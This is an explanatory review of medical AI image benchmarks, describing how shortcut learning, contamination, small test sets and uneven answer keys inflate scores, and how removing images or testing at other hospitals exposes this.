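# Medical AI Benchmarks: Shortcut Learning, Brittle Scores and Evaluation by Clinicians

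## What medical image benchmarks contain, and what shortcut learning means

Medical AI benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, which researchers use to score and compare AI models on medical tasks. Many of the questions come with an image, such as an X-ray, a photograph of a rash or a slide of tissue. The models that answer them are multimodal, meaning they take both images and text as input. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them. On some benchmarks, the best models now score well above the human scores published for comparison.

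Researchers disagree about whether such scores show that a model can interpret a medical image. A model can sometimes find the right answer in the wording of the question, or reproduce it from training data. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset but isn't the evidence the task's designers meant to test. Shortcut learning means that a model comes to rely on such cues. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress-tested six leading models in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a study from Microsoft Research. They removed the images, reordered the answer options and swapped one image for another, and concluded that high scores can hide shortcut learning. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study in June 2026.

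### From an image and a question to a score

A typical multimodal model is a language model with an added vision encoder. The encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, the same form the language model uses for pieces of words. The model then processes patches and words together and produces its answer one piece of text at a time. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, describes its August 2026 model Qwen3.8-27B as a language model with a vision encoder. The user instructions include a sample message with a picture of four circles, a geometry question and five answer options. Medical benchmarks present questions to models in the same way. This design does not force the answer to depend on the image, because the model also accepts words alone.

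Research teams prompt models in different ways. In *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent the model the question, the options and all the images in one message, with an instruction to think step by step. After the model replied with its reasoning, they asked for the letter of its answer in a second message and recorded that letter. Gu and colleagues told the models in their main tests to reply with only the chosen option.

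*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for language models, gives the usual marking rule, in which an answer gets 1 if the chosen option exactly matches the key and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score, or accuracy, is the average of these marks. The written reasoning doesn't affect the score, so a correct choice gets 1 even if it follows a false description of the image.

An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing. With *k* options, chance is 1/*k*, so it is 50% for yes/no questions, 20% for five options and 10% for ten. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 70.92% on yes/no questions from one benchmark, VQA-RAD, and 72.18% on five-option questions from another, MedXpertQA-MM. The first score is about 42% of the way from chance to a perfect score and the second about 65%, even though the two accuracies are similar.

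Small test sets can also make comparisons between models unreliable. The yes/no set had only 251 questions, and on it the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 74.90%, ten questions ahead of GPT-5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model had overfitted to the dataset or that GPT-5 reasoned more conservatively. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), a later commentary on the same results, suggests instead that the gap may reflect variability in a small test set, which is probably enough to explain it.

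### The main benchmarks

Gu and colleagues used the first six benchmarks in the table below. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the last one and compared it with several earlier ones. Further details come from two papers on newly trained medical models, *OctoMed* (2025) and *InfiMed2* (2026).

| Benchmark | Source of the material | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Image Challenge | Weekly quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine* | Five options | 947 questions collected (*OctoMed*); 743 used by Gu and colleagues |
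| JAMA Clinical Challenge | Case quiz of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* | Multiple choice | 1,141 questions used by Gu and colleagues |
| VQA-RAD | Radiology images from MedPix, an online teaching collection | Yes/no and open questions | 2,244 questions on 314 images (Wang and colleagues) |
| PMC-VQA | Figures from biomedical papers | Multiple choice | Over 227,000 questions on 149,000 images (*OctoMed*) |
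| OmniMedVQA | 73 existing image datasets, covering 12 types of imaging (*InfiMed2*) | Multiple choice | 127,995 questions on 118,010 images (Zuo and colleagues) |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays with radiologists' reports | The model writes a report | No fixed questions |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Licensing and specialty examinations, and image quizzes | Five options | 2,000 questions on 2,852 images (Zuo and colleagues) |

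The two journal quizzes present real clinical cases. The amount of text in NEJM items varies, and some have almost none. Gu and colleagues reproduce one that has only an image, the question "What is the diagnosis?" and five options: carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. The answer is dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin. They left out NEJM items whose graphic images triggered content filters, so their set is smaller than the full collection. Each JAMA item has a short description of a patient and one or more images, which may be scans, photographs of skin or tissue slides.

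The "VQA" in three of the benchmarks' names stands for visual question answering, which means answering a written question about an image. Questions in VQA-RAD are short, along the lines of "Is the heart enlarged?" Zuo and colleagues criticise this older group for testing basic perception and knowledge with simple questions, and say that software generated the questions from image captions. The claim about software goes too far for VQA-RAD. The title of the 2018 paper that introduced the dataset calls its questions "clinically generated", and Wang and colleagues report that clinicians curated them by hand.

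Scores published under the same benchmark name may come from different test sets. For PMC-VQA, *OctoMed* used a test set of 2,000 questions that people had checked, while Zuo and colleagues list a set of 33,430.

In MIMIC-CXR, the model writes a report on a chest X-ray, and software compares it with the radiologist's. With no answer options to guess from, the task has no chance level in the usual sense. Gu and colleagues used five measures for this comparison. One counts overlapping runs of words, two estimate similarity of meaning, one checks whether the same findings and relations between findings appear in both reports, and one is a composite meant to track clinical correctness. Word overlap alone would be a poor guide, since "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" differ by one word but describe opposite findings.

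MedXpertQA-MM is the most elaborate of the seven. Zuo and colleagues began with 10,868 image questions from American licensing examinations, specialty board examinations, radiology examinations and the NEJM Image Challenge. They kept the 2,125 that were hard for both people and a panel of AI models. They then removed near-duplicates, had two language models reword the questions and add wrong options (distractors), and asked licensed physicians to correct the results. In one item, the test-taker sees the history, vital signs, laboratory values and abdominal CT scan of a man who has been vomiting, and must choose the best next step in his care. Because some questions come from the NEJM Image Challenge, good results on both benchmarks are not fully independent evidence.

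### Published claims to exceed physicians

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-5 scored 72.18% on MedXpertQA-MM, against 42.80% for the older GPT-4o and 45.53% for the human comparison group. They described this as "above human-expert performance" and wrote that the model appears to combine text and images in a way that "even experienced clinicians struggle to match". They also inferred its "readiness for high-stakes clinical reasoning tasks" from an average of 95.22% on sample questions for the US medical licensing examination, which it received as text. They cautioned, however, that standardised tests leave out much of the complexity and uncertainty of medical practice.

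The human average comes from Zuo and colleagues and cannot be used to compare models with experienced clinicians. The "pre-licensed" experts were senior medical students and trainees preparing for licensing examinations, and they did not take the finished benchmark. Zuo and colleagues took their answers from the records of the original question sources. They had also used such records to select questions that people found hard, which lowered the human average. The selection may have lowered GPT-4o's score in a similar way, because an earlier version of it was one of the models used to judge difficulty. GPT-5 beat the recorded human average by a wide margin, but it is unknown how practising specialists would score on these 2,000 questions.

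Wang and colleagues interpret GPT-5's gain of about 29 percentage points over GPT-4o on MedXpertQA's multimodal half as a sign that the model integrates visual and textual cues better. But GPT-5 also gained about 26 points on the text-only half, so better reasoning about text could account for much of the rise. The similar gains prove little by themselves, since Zuo and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two halves, which differ in their options and filtering.

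Wang and colleagues' worked example, the case of the vomiting man, has the same weakness. GPT-5's answer, a suspected torn oesophagus, was correct, but its written explanation bases this on crackling under the skin above the breastbone and blood in the vomit, both of which are described in the text of the question. The explanation cites the scan only to support a separate diagnosis, an inflamed pancreas.

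Scores have since risen further. VentureBeat reported in April 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark scored 78.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents health as a major use of the model and describes work with over 1,000 physicians on its training data. *From Small to Large* (2026) more recently claimed expert-level performance, but on questions without images. The strongest of fourteen models beat the published expert score by 7.7 points on one set of examination questions and narrowly on a set about research papers, but fell short of it on a third set.

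Many of these comparisons rest on an assumption identified in *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), that higher accuracy on an image benchmark reflects greater visual understanding. Even for their own benchmark, Zuo and colleagues caution that "benchmark performance does not imply clinical readiness" and recommend safeguards such as uncertainty estimates and structured oversight.

### How a model can reach a right answer

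An invented question shows why the assumption can fail. A tall, thin 22-year-old man has sudden pain on the left side of his chest and is short of breath. He has no fever or injury. The question includes a chest X-ray, and the options are heart failure, pneumonia, collapsed lung, rib fracture and lung cancer. The correct answer is collapsed lung.

A model might reach the correct answer by reading the image, which shows a thin line where the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall and no lung markings beyond it. It might also reach the answer from the text alone. A lung that collapses without injury is a textbook condition of tall, thin young men, the lack of fever counts against pneumonia, the lack of injury counts against a fracture, and the two remaining diseases are rare at 22. Or the model could recall the answer from memory, if the question and its answer were on a website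 in the training data. The model would score 1 in all three cases. Testing it on a second patient with the same history but a normal X-ray would show whether it used the image, because only a model that did would have reason to drop the diagnosis.

A model can also combine these routes. If it can rule out three of five options from the text, guessing between the other two succeeds half the time. It can therefore score well above the 20% chance level without the image, even when the text does not determine the answer.

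Inferring the answer from the text is a shortcut here only because the question is meant to test whether the model can read an X-ray. Gu and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia because a productive cough and a fever often go with it in the training data. A physician would rightly use those symptoms too, but a diagnosis based on them doesn't show that the model can find pneumonia on an X-ray. Other shortcuts have no medical value, such as choosing an answer because question writers tend to put the right one in that position.

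A model can answer from memory if its training data included a benchmark's questions or answers, a problem called contamination. The risk is especially high for material from public quizzes and examinations. Zuo and colleagues reworded their questions partly for this reason, and their checks on GPT-4o's output indicated a low risk of leakage. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model and they released the benchmark in early 2025, so their checks cannot rule out contamination in models trained after the release.

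A model is brittle if its answers change a great deal after changes to the input that should not matter, or fail to change when the evidence does. A shortcut is one possible cause, but random variation between runs or an unusually difficult image can produce similar results. The opposite of brittleness is robustness, which Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, define broadly as consistent predictions when the data shift. They found no robustness assessment for about 31% of the over 50 biomedical models they examined. For another third, the evidence was steady performance across several datasets, which they consider weak evidence because the relationship between the datasets is generally unknown.

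The broader issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The invented question may fairly test whether a model knows how collapsed lungs usually present, but it has low validity as a test of reading X-rays, even with accurate marking.

Whether a benchmark permits a shortcut is a separate question from whether a model uses one. Asadi and colleagues found that models often answer image questions correctly with the image withheld. This shows a fault in the benchmark, but it doesn't establish that the models ignore the image when they have it. A model might read the X-ray well and rely on the patient's history only when the image is missing.

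The remedies differ as well. MMMU-Pro, a general examination benchmark with a medical section, removed questions that models could reliably solve without images and raised the number of options to as many as ten. Such editing can make scores more informative, but it doesn't change the models. A model that relies on a typical history even when the X-ray contradicts it will still make that mistake with a patient after the benchmark has been edited.

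## Tests at other hospitals: shortcuts in medical image classifiers

Stress tests of multimodal models follow earlier work on image classifiers. An image classifier takes only an image and gives a probability for each diagnosis, so any shortcut it uses must be in the image. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers found many such shortcuts, mainly by testing classifiers on images from other hospitals or by altering one detail of an image. In 2026, researchers examined whether changes to training can remove them.

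These studies usually report the AUC, or area under the curve, instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the model tends to give higher scores to patients without the disease.

### Why training favours shortcuts

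During training, a model predicts the diagnosis for each image, a formula called the loss measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. Because the loss depends only on the predictions and the labels, any feature that helps to predict the label will lower it, whether it is a sign of disease or a piece of equipment. If both are present, the model tends to rely on the one that is easier to detect. A chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, stands out clearly on an X-ray, while the edge of the lung may be a faint line. Once the model predicts most labels correctly from the drain, learning to detect the edge of the lung would reduce the loss only slightly.

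Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe the mechanism more exactly. Ordinary training tends to match a model's predicted probabilities to the frequency of disease in each group of images. In their training data, a drain appeared in 75% of the images with a collapsed lung and 25% of the images without a collapsed lung. If the two diagnoses are equally common, the odds of a collapsed lung are 3 to 1 when there is a drain and 1 to 3 when there isn't. Given two images with identical lungs, a model that follows these frequencies will assign nine times higher odds to the one with the drain, which is correct for the training data.

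The classifier fails when drains no longer accompany collapsed lungs. On a small test set where every collapsed lung had a drain and no other image did, its AUC was 0.995. On a set with the opposite pairing, it was 0.23. An AUC this far below 0.5 points to a misleading cue, because images that were just harder to read would have pushed it towards 0.5.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

A hospital can act as a cue in the same way. Suppose that hospital A X-rays mostly intensive-care patients and hospital B mostly outpatients. Each supplies 1,000 images, and 900 of A's and 100 of B's show pneumonia. A model that can only tell the hospitals apart labels every image from A as pneumonia and every image from B as clear. It is right on 1,800 of the 2,000 images, which gives it an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.90. It would score the same on new patients from A and B.

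Hospital C has 300 cases of pneumonia among 1,000 images. If its images resemble A's, the model labels them all pneumonia and is right 30% of the time. If they resemble B's, the model labels none of them pneumonia and is right 70% of the time, but it misses all 300 cases. The AUC is 0.5 either way, because the model gives every image the same score.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a milder version of this in 158,323 real chest X-rays. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from an Indiana network. Predicting pneumonia in the Mount Sinai and NIH patients from their hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The table gives the AUCs of the three classifiers the team trained.

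| Training images | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The classifier trained on both hospital systems scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when each system's images were scored separately. On each system's images, it did about as well as the classifier trained on that system alone. Training on both therefore made it little better at reading lungs from either system, and most of the apparent gain came from distinguishing the two groups of patients.

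The jointly trained classifier's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but it was still the highest of the three classifiers there, so the extra images may have helped. The inflated part of its score did not carry over. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.

A second experiment isolated the cause better. Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both halves had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test set but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The larger the difference in pneumonia rates, the higher the AUC on the pooled test set, with no improvement in Indiana.

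Another classifier identified the source hospital system of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but cropping them out would not have been enough to hide the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 on average were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department had different rates of pneumonia, and a classifier separated portable X-rays taken in the two departments without error.

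### Changing one detail of the image

A comparison between hospitals changes many things at once, but Winkler and colleagues varied only the ink on the skin in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin, then gave both versions to a classifier marketed in Europe as a medical device. The ink lowered the classifier's specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%, raising the number of false alarms among 107 harmless moles from 17 to 58.

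Each mole was compared with itself, so harder patients cannot explain the change. The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised melanoma scores in general and pushed many harmless moles over the fixed threshold. Cropping the pictures to the lesion reduced the false alarms to three, fewer than in the unmarked photographs, so ink may not have been the only thing near the edges that misled the classifier. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training, but their test does not show where the association came from.

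In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested COVID-19 classifiers on X-rays from other hospitals and also changed single details in the images. They built the classifiers as several other teams had, using positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and negative ones from the NIH, so every difference between the two sources also distinguished positive X-rays from negative ones. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

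The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs, which could have explained the gap. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did when they used simpler classifiers.

They then swapped the small left or right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by a factor of about 280 and raised them for the negative image by a factor of about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had as large an effect. This is much stronger evidence about the cue than the fall in Spain, although it comes from a single pair of images.

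Later work has made such checks easier to run at scale. *RoentMod* (2025) uses an image generator to edit real chest X-rays, and its results suggest that some classifiers treat one disease as a proxy for another that often accompanies it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examines the data instead of the classifier. It found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

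### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

A test at another hospital won't reveal that a classifier relies on a cue if the cue is equally common there. Chest drains may be such a cue, since doctors in most hospitals use them to treat collapsed lungs. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the errors of a classifier trained on NIH images. Many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, although a missed case is most dangerous in untreated patients.

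The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself measure how much the classifier relied on drains, because the untreated collapsed lungs may also have been harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found similar gaps where no shortcut was evident. For example, a hip-fracture classifier detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

Classifiers can also detect patient characteristics in images from other hospitals. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally consider impossible to see in a scan. The AUC on X-rays was 0.91 to 0.99, and the classifiers also worked on data from other institutions. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and using age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65.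 In most cases, the classifiers performed nearly as well with only a ninth of the image.

These experiments show that the cue is available, but they do not test whether diagnostic classifiers rely on it. The result also may not extend to every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, predictions of age and sex carried over between institutions, but predictions of race did not. The paper's explanation is that the models inferred race from other characteristics that differed between the groups.

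### Retraining and balancing the data

If a shortcut comes from an accidental pattern in the training data, weakening that pattern should help. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, built a training set of chest X-rays in which 95% of the images showed either a man with fluid around the lungs or a woman without it. On a test set with the reverse pattern, the classifier had an AUC of 0.46. They then repeated images of the rare combinations during training to weaken the pattern, and the AUC rose to 0.84.

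Even after balancing, the part of the model's internal representation reserved for diagnosing fluid still revealed the patient's sex 67% of the time, compared with 85% before balancing and 50% for guessing. Adding a penalty on statistical dependence between the two parts of the representation lowered this to 54% but barely changed the AUC on the reversed test, which was 0.85. In a second task, on retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern, the same penalty raised the AUC on the reversed test from 0.90 to 0.98. Information about the cue that remains in the representation can therefore lower performance on the reversed test, but does not always do so.

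Kina and Petersen kept the trained network unchanged and corrected its output separately for images with and without drains. The AUC on their reversed set rose from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network must have retained some information about the lungs. On the set where drains and disease occurred together, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, since much of the earlier score had come from the drains. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data worked less well, with an AUC of 0.45 on the reversed set.

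All of these repairs require knowing what the cue is and which images have it. Kina and Petersen's correction also requires that information for each new patient. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses the harder case in which hospital records do not identify the groups where a model fails.

### External testing when the training data are unknown

A fall in performance at a new hospital shows that the original score does not hold there, but not whether a shortcut caused the fall, or which one. The new patients may have milder disease, or the hospital may use different labelling rules. Performance can also fall within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on a second set of patients from the institution that had supplied its training data, and the AUC dropped from 0.76 to 0.67.

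The method also depends on knowing what data the model was trained on. Zech and colleagues could call Indiana external because they had chosen every training image themselves. Nobody outside the developer can be sure that a test set is external to a multimodal model trained on web-scale data. Even a benchmark from a hospital the developer never worked with may be contaminated, since large X-ray collections and journal figures are online. Kina and Petersen had a small version of this problem with two ready-made medical image encoders, because they had to rely on the documentation to establish that their test collections were new. Only 9.8% of the biomedical models that Xian and colleagues reviewed came with an evaluation on data from external sites.

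Testing on unpublished images from a hospital's own archive would avoid the problem of memorised answers, but researchers would still not know which accidental patterns the model had learned. Without the training data, it is hard to build a test set that reverses those patterns, as Kina and Petersen did with drains. Researchers can change a model's input without knowing the patterns. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, swapping the images given to multimodal models whose full training data they could not inspect.

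## Tests that remove the image

The simplest stress test repeats a benchmark's questions without their images. The share a model still answers correctly is its text-only accuracy. If a question requires the image, the model should either decline to answer or do no better than chance.

### NEJM and JAMA questions without images

Gu and colleagues first removed the images from the JAMA Clinical Challenge and the NEJM Image Challenge. The table gives accuracies (%) from their 2025 preprint.

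| Model | JAMA, with images | JAMA, text only | NEJM, with images | NEJM, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.59 | 82.91 | 80.89 | 67.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.84 | 74.93 | 79.95 | 65.01 |
| OpenAI o3 | 84.75 | 82.65 | 80.89 | 67.03 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 80.46 | 78.44 | 75.91 | 66.49 |
| GPT-4o | 69.94 | 68.89 | 66.90 | 37.28 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 38.21 | 32.60 | 33.16 | 25.30 |

When the images were removed, GPT-5's score fell by 3.68 percentage points on JAMA and 13.33 on NEJM, so for GPT-5 the JAMA quiz is mostly a test of written cases. The amount of text probably explains much of the difference, since every JAMA item describes a patient and some NEJM items have almost no text.

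The NEJM loss is a net figure. GPT-5 gave 601 correct answers with the images and 502 without them, but some answers may have changed from wrong to right when the images were removed. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, tracked such changes question by question. They gave 20 models 2,579 image questions from Japan's licensing examinations for 11 health professions, with and without the images. They classified each model's pair of answers to a question as correct both times, correct only with the image, correct only without it, or wrong both times.

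Removing the images lowered the proprietary models' accuracy by 5.7 points on the physicians' examination and 39.8 points on the public health nurses' examination. How much these models appear to rely on images can therefore depend on who wrote the questions and for whom. The nursing figure is imprecise, because the published accuracies imply that it rests on only 36 questions. Xun and colleagues also found little sign that the eight models built for medicine used the images, but five of them scored below 30% even with the images and so had few correct answers to lose.

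In their second test, Gu and colleagues used only 175 NEJM questions that clinicians had judged to need the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. Guessing among five options would give about 35 correct answers, and GPT-5 gave 66 without the images, far more than luck can explain. Also without images, o3 scored 37.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.1% and o4-mini 33.7%.

Something in the text must have helped the models, even though clinicians thought the text insufficient. Some items, such as the dermatomyositis question, contain very little text. Without the photograph, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini still chose dermatomyositis, while o3 chose endocarditis. Gu and colleagues picked this item as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

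GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, well below chance, because it mostly refused to answer. Refusing is sensible when the image is missing, but it counts as a wrong answer. Text-only accuracy therefore depends on whether a model answers as well as on what it can infer from the text. Refusals may also explain part of GPT-4o's drop of almost 30 points on the full NEJM set.

Gu and colleagues' robustness score treats accuracy without images inconsistently. In the first test, any loss of accuracy when the images are removed counts as fragility, so a model that ignored every image would have a fragility of 0. In the second, any accuracy that remains above chance counts as fragility. On a scale from 0 to 1, their formulas give GPT-4o a fragility of 0.12 in the first test and 0 in the second, and GPT-5 a fragility of 0.07 in the first and 0.22 in the second.

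### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues divide a model's text-only accuracy by its accuracy with images and call the result the mirage score. The name comes from their term for a model's confident description of an image it never received. A score of 100% means that the model was just as accurate without the images.

Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. Three were medical or biological: VQA-RAD, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, which has questions about microscope images. The other three covered general examination questions and videos. The models' average mirage scores were 70% to 80%. Mirage scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and Asadi and colleagues report that the medical ones were at the upper end. They also report that every model got more of its accuracy from the text alone than from adding the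 images.

Some of their other figures do not fit this account. In a later filtering step, they counted the questions that three of the models answered correctly without images. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions, or 32.1%, compared with 68.8% with images. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them. These figures give mirage scores of 47% and 49%, so adding the images more than doubled the model's score on both benchmarks. These figures and the earlier ones may come from different runs.

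The same counts do not show that mirage scores are higher on medical benchmarks than on general ones. Averaged over the three models, the mirage score is about 63% on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, and 64% on MMMU-Pro, the general examination benchmark. The higher medical scores may be due in large part to VQA-RAD, for which Asadi and colleagues used only yes/no questions.

Yes/no questions inflate the mirage score because the formula doesn't subtract chance. Suppose a model scores 70% on a balanced yes/no set with the images and tosses a coin without them. Its text-only accuracy is 50%, so its mirage score is 50/70, or 71%, although its answers without the images contain no information at all. One correction is to subtract chance from both accuracies before dividing:

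(text-only accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

For the coin-tossing model, this gives (50 − 50)/(70 − 50), or zero. The next table shows some of the results above with the correction applied, all from five-option questions.

| Model and questions | With images | Text only | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 743 NEJM questions | 80.9% | 67.6% | 84% | 78% |
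| GPT-5, 175 NEJM questions needing the image | 66.3% | 37.7% | 57% | 38% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Chance explains little of GPT-5's result on the full NEJM set. It matters more on the harder sets, where the uncorrected score makes the models look much less dependent on images. The two Gemini models differ by a factor of two after the correction, so an average over models hides large differences between them.

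### Uneven answer keys

Subtracting 1/*k* from a score doesn't fully correct for guessing if some answers are correct more often than others. PMC-VQA has four options per question, so chance is nominally 25%. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that B is the correct answer to 31.9% of the 2,000 test questions, so a model that always answers B would score about seven points above chance.

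Several small models lost much of their accuracy on PMC-VQA without the images. Qwen3-VL-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, fell from 48.7% to 32.9%, only one point above the score for always answering B. Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 53.9% to 36.5%. Unlike GPT-5 on the journal quizzes, these models got most of their advantage over a constant answer from the images. The benchmarks may explain part of this difference, since PMC-VQA questions don't include the long case descriptions found in JAMA.

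Two other small models, SmolVLM2 and InternVL2, both scored 21.9% without images. Both probably answered A every time, because A is the correct answer to 21.9% of the questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models fell back on the most frequent answer position, but A is only the third most frequent. If SmolVLM2 did always answer A, its loss of 19.6 points is partly a result of that letter, since it would have lost only about 10 points by always answering B.

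Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B further on explanations written by a much larger model. The resulting model, the study's main product, scored 64.9% with images. They conclude that it relies on image content, but they left it out of the image-removal test because the extra training might have changed how much it relied on text. The training strengthened a preference for certain answer letters. Accuracy was 71.6% when the correct answer was C and 31.1% when it was D.

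An uneven answer key can distort scores much more on yes/no questions. Lotfinia and colleagues gave MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model, 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. It scored 55.3%, while two multimodal systems that received the X-rays scored 47.9% (LLaVA-Med-7B) and 46.6% (Mistral-Small-4-119B). On 452 of the questions, the finding was always present, so always answering Yes would have scored 100%. MedGemma scored 91.8% on these because it usually answered Yes, as it did for 92.6% of all questions about whether a finding was present.

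On another 1,400 questions, the same model scored 46.4%, while always answering No would have scored 53.6%. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on cases with the finding and on cases without it. Any constant answer scores 50% on this measure. Across all questions about whether a finding was present, the text-only model scored 49.4%, while the multimodal systems that used the image scored at least 62.3%.

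A low average score can also hide the fact that a model gives the same answer to almost every question. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) introduced a set of CT and MRI questions on which text-only accuracy falls close to chance. Without the scan, MedGemma-4B nearly always chose "no pathology seen", so it was very accurate on normal cases and very inaccurate on abnormal ones. GPT-5 spread its choices across the options. Both models were guessing, but MedGemma-4B's pattern would miss almost every disease in a clinic.

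### Telling the model that the image is missing

In their main experiment, Asadi and colleagues did not tell the model that the image was missing. For MedXpertQA-MM, they still instructed it to answer from "the provided medical image" and to select exactly one option. They then gave GPT-5.1 a second version of the prompt, in which they said that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason.

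GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told to guess without the images than when the images were removed silently. This held on all three benchmarks compared, MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher with silent removal in 23 and with the guessing instruction in five, and the scores were tied in two. The questions and options were identical in both conditions, so the model had no less information when it guessed.

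Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two modes. It reasons cautiously from the visible text when it treats the image as missing, and it also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it treats the image as present. They acknowledge that this mechanism is an inference.

A simpler explanation is that the extra sentences changed several things at once. They disclosed that the image was missing, invited a guess, asked for a written reason and contradicted the earlier instruction to use the image. Any of these changes could lower accuracy, and the comparison covers only one model. Testing each sentence separately, and asking for a reason while the image is present, would help identify the cause.

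Even if the mechanism remains unclear, this result matters to benchmark developers who screen out questions that don't need an image by telling a model the image is missing and asking it to guess. If a model does better when nobody mentions the missing image, this screening will leave in some questions that the model can answer from the text.

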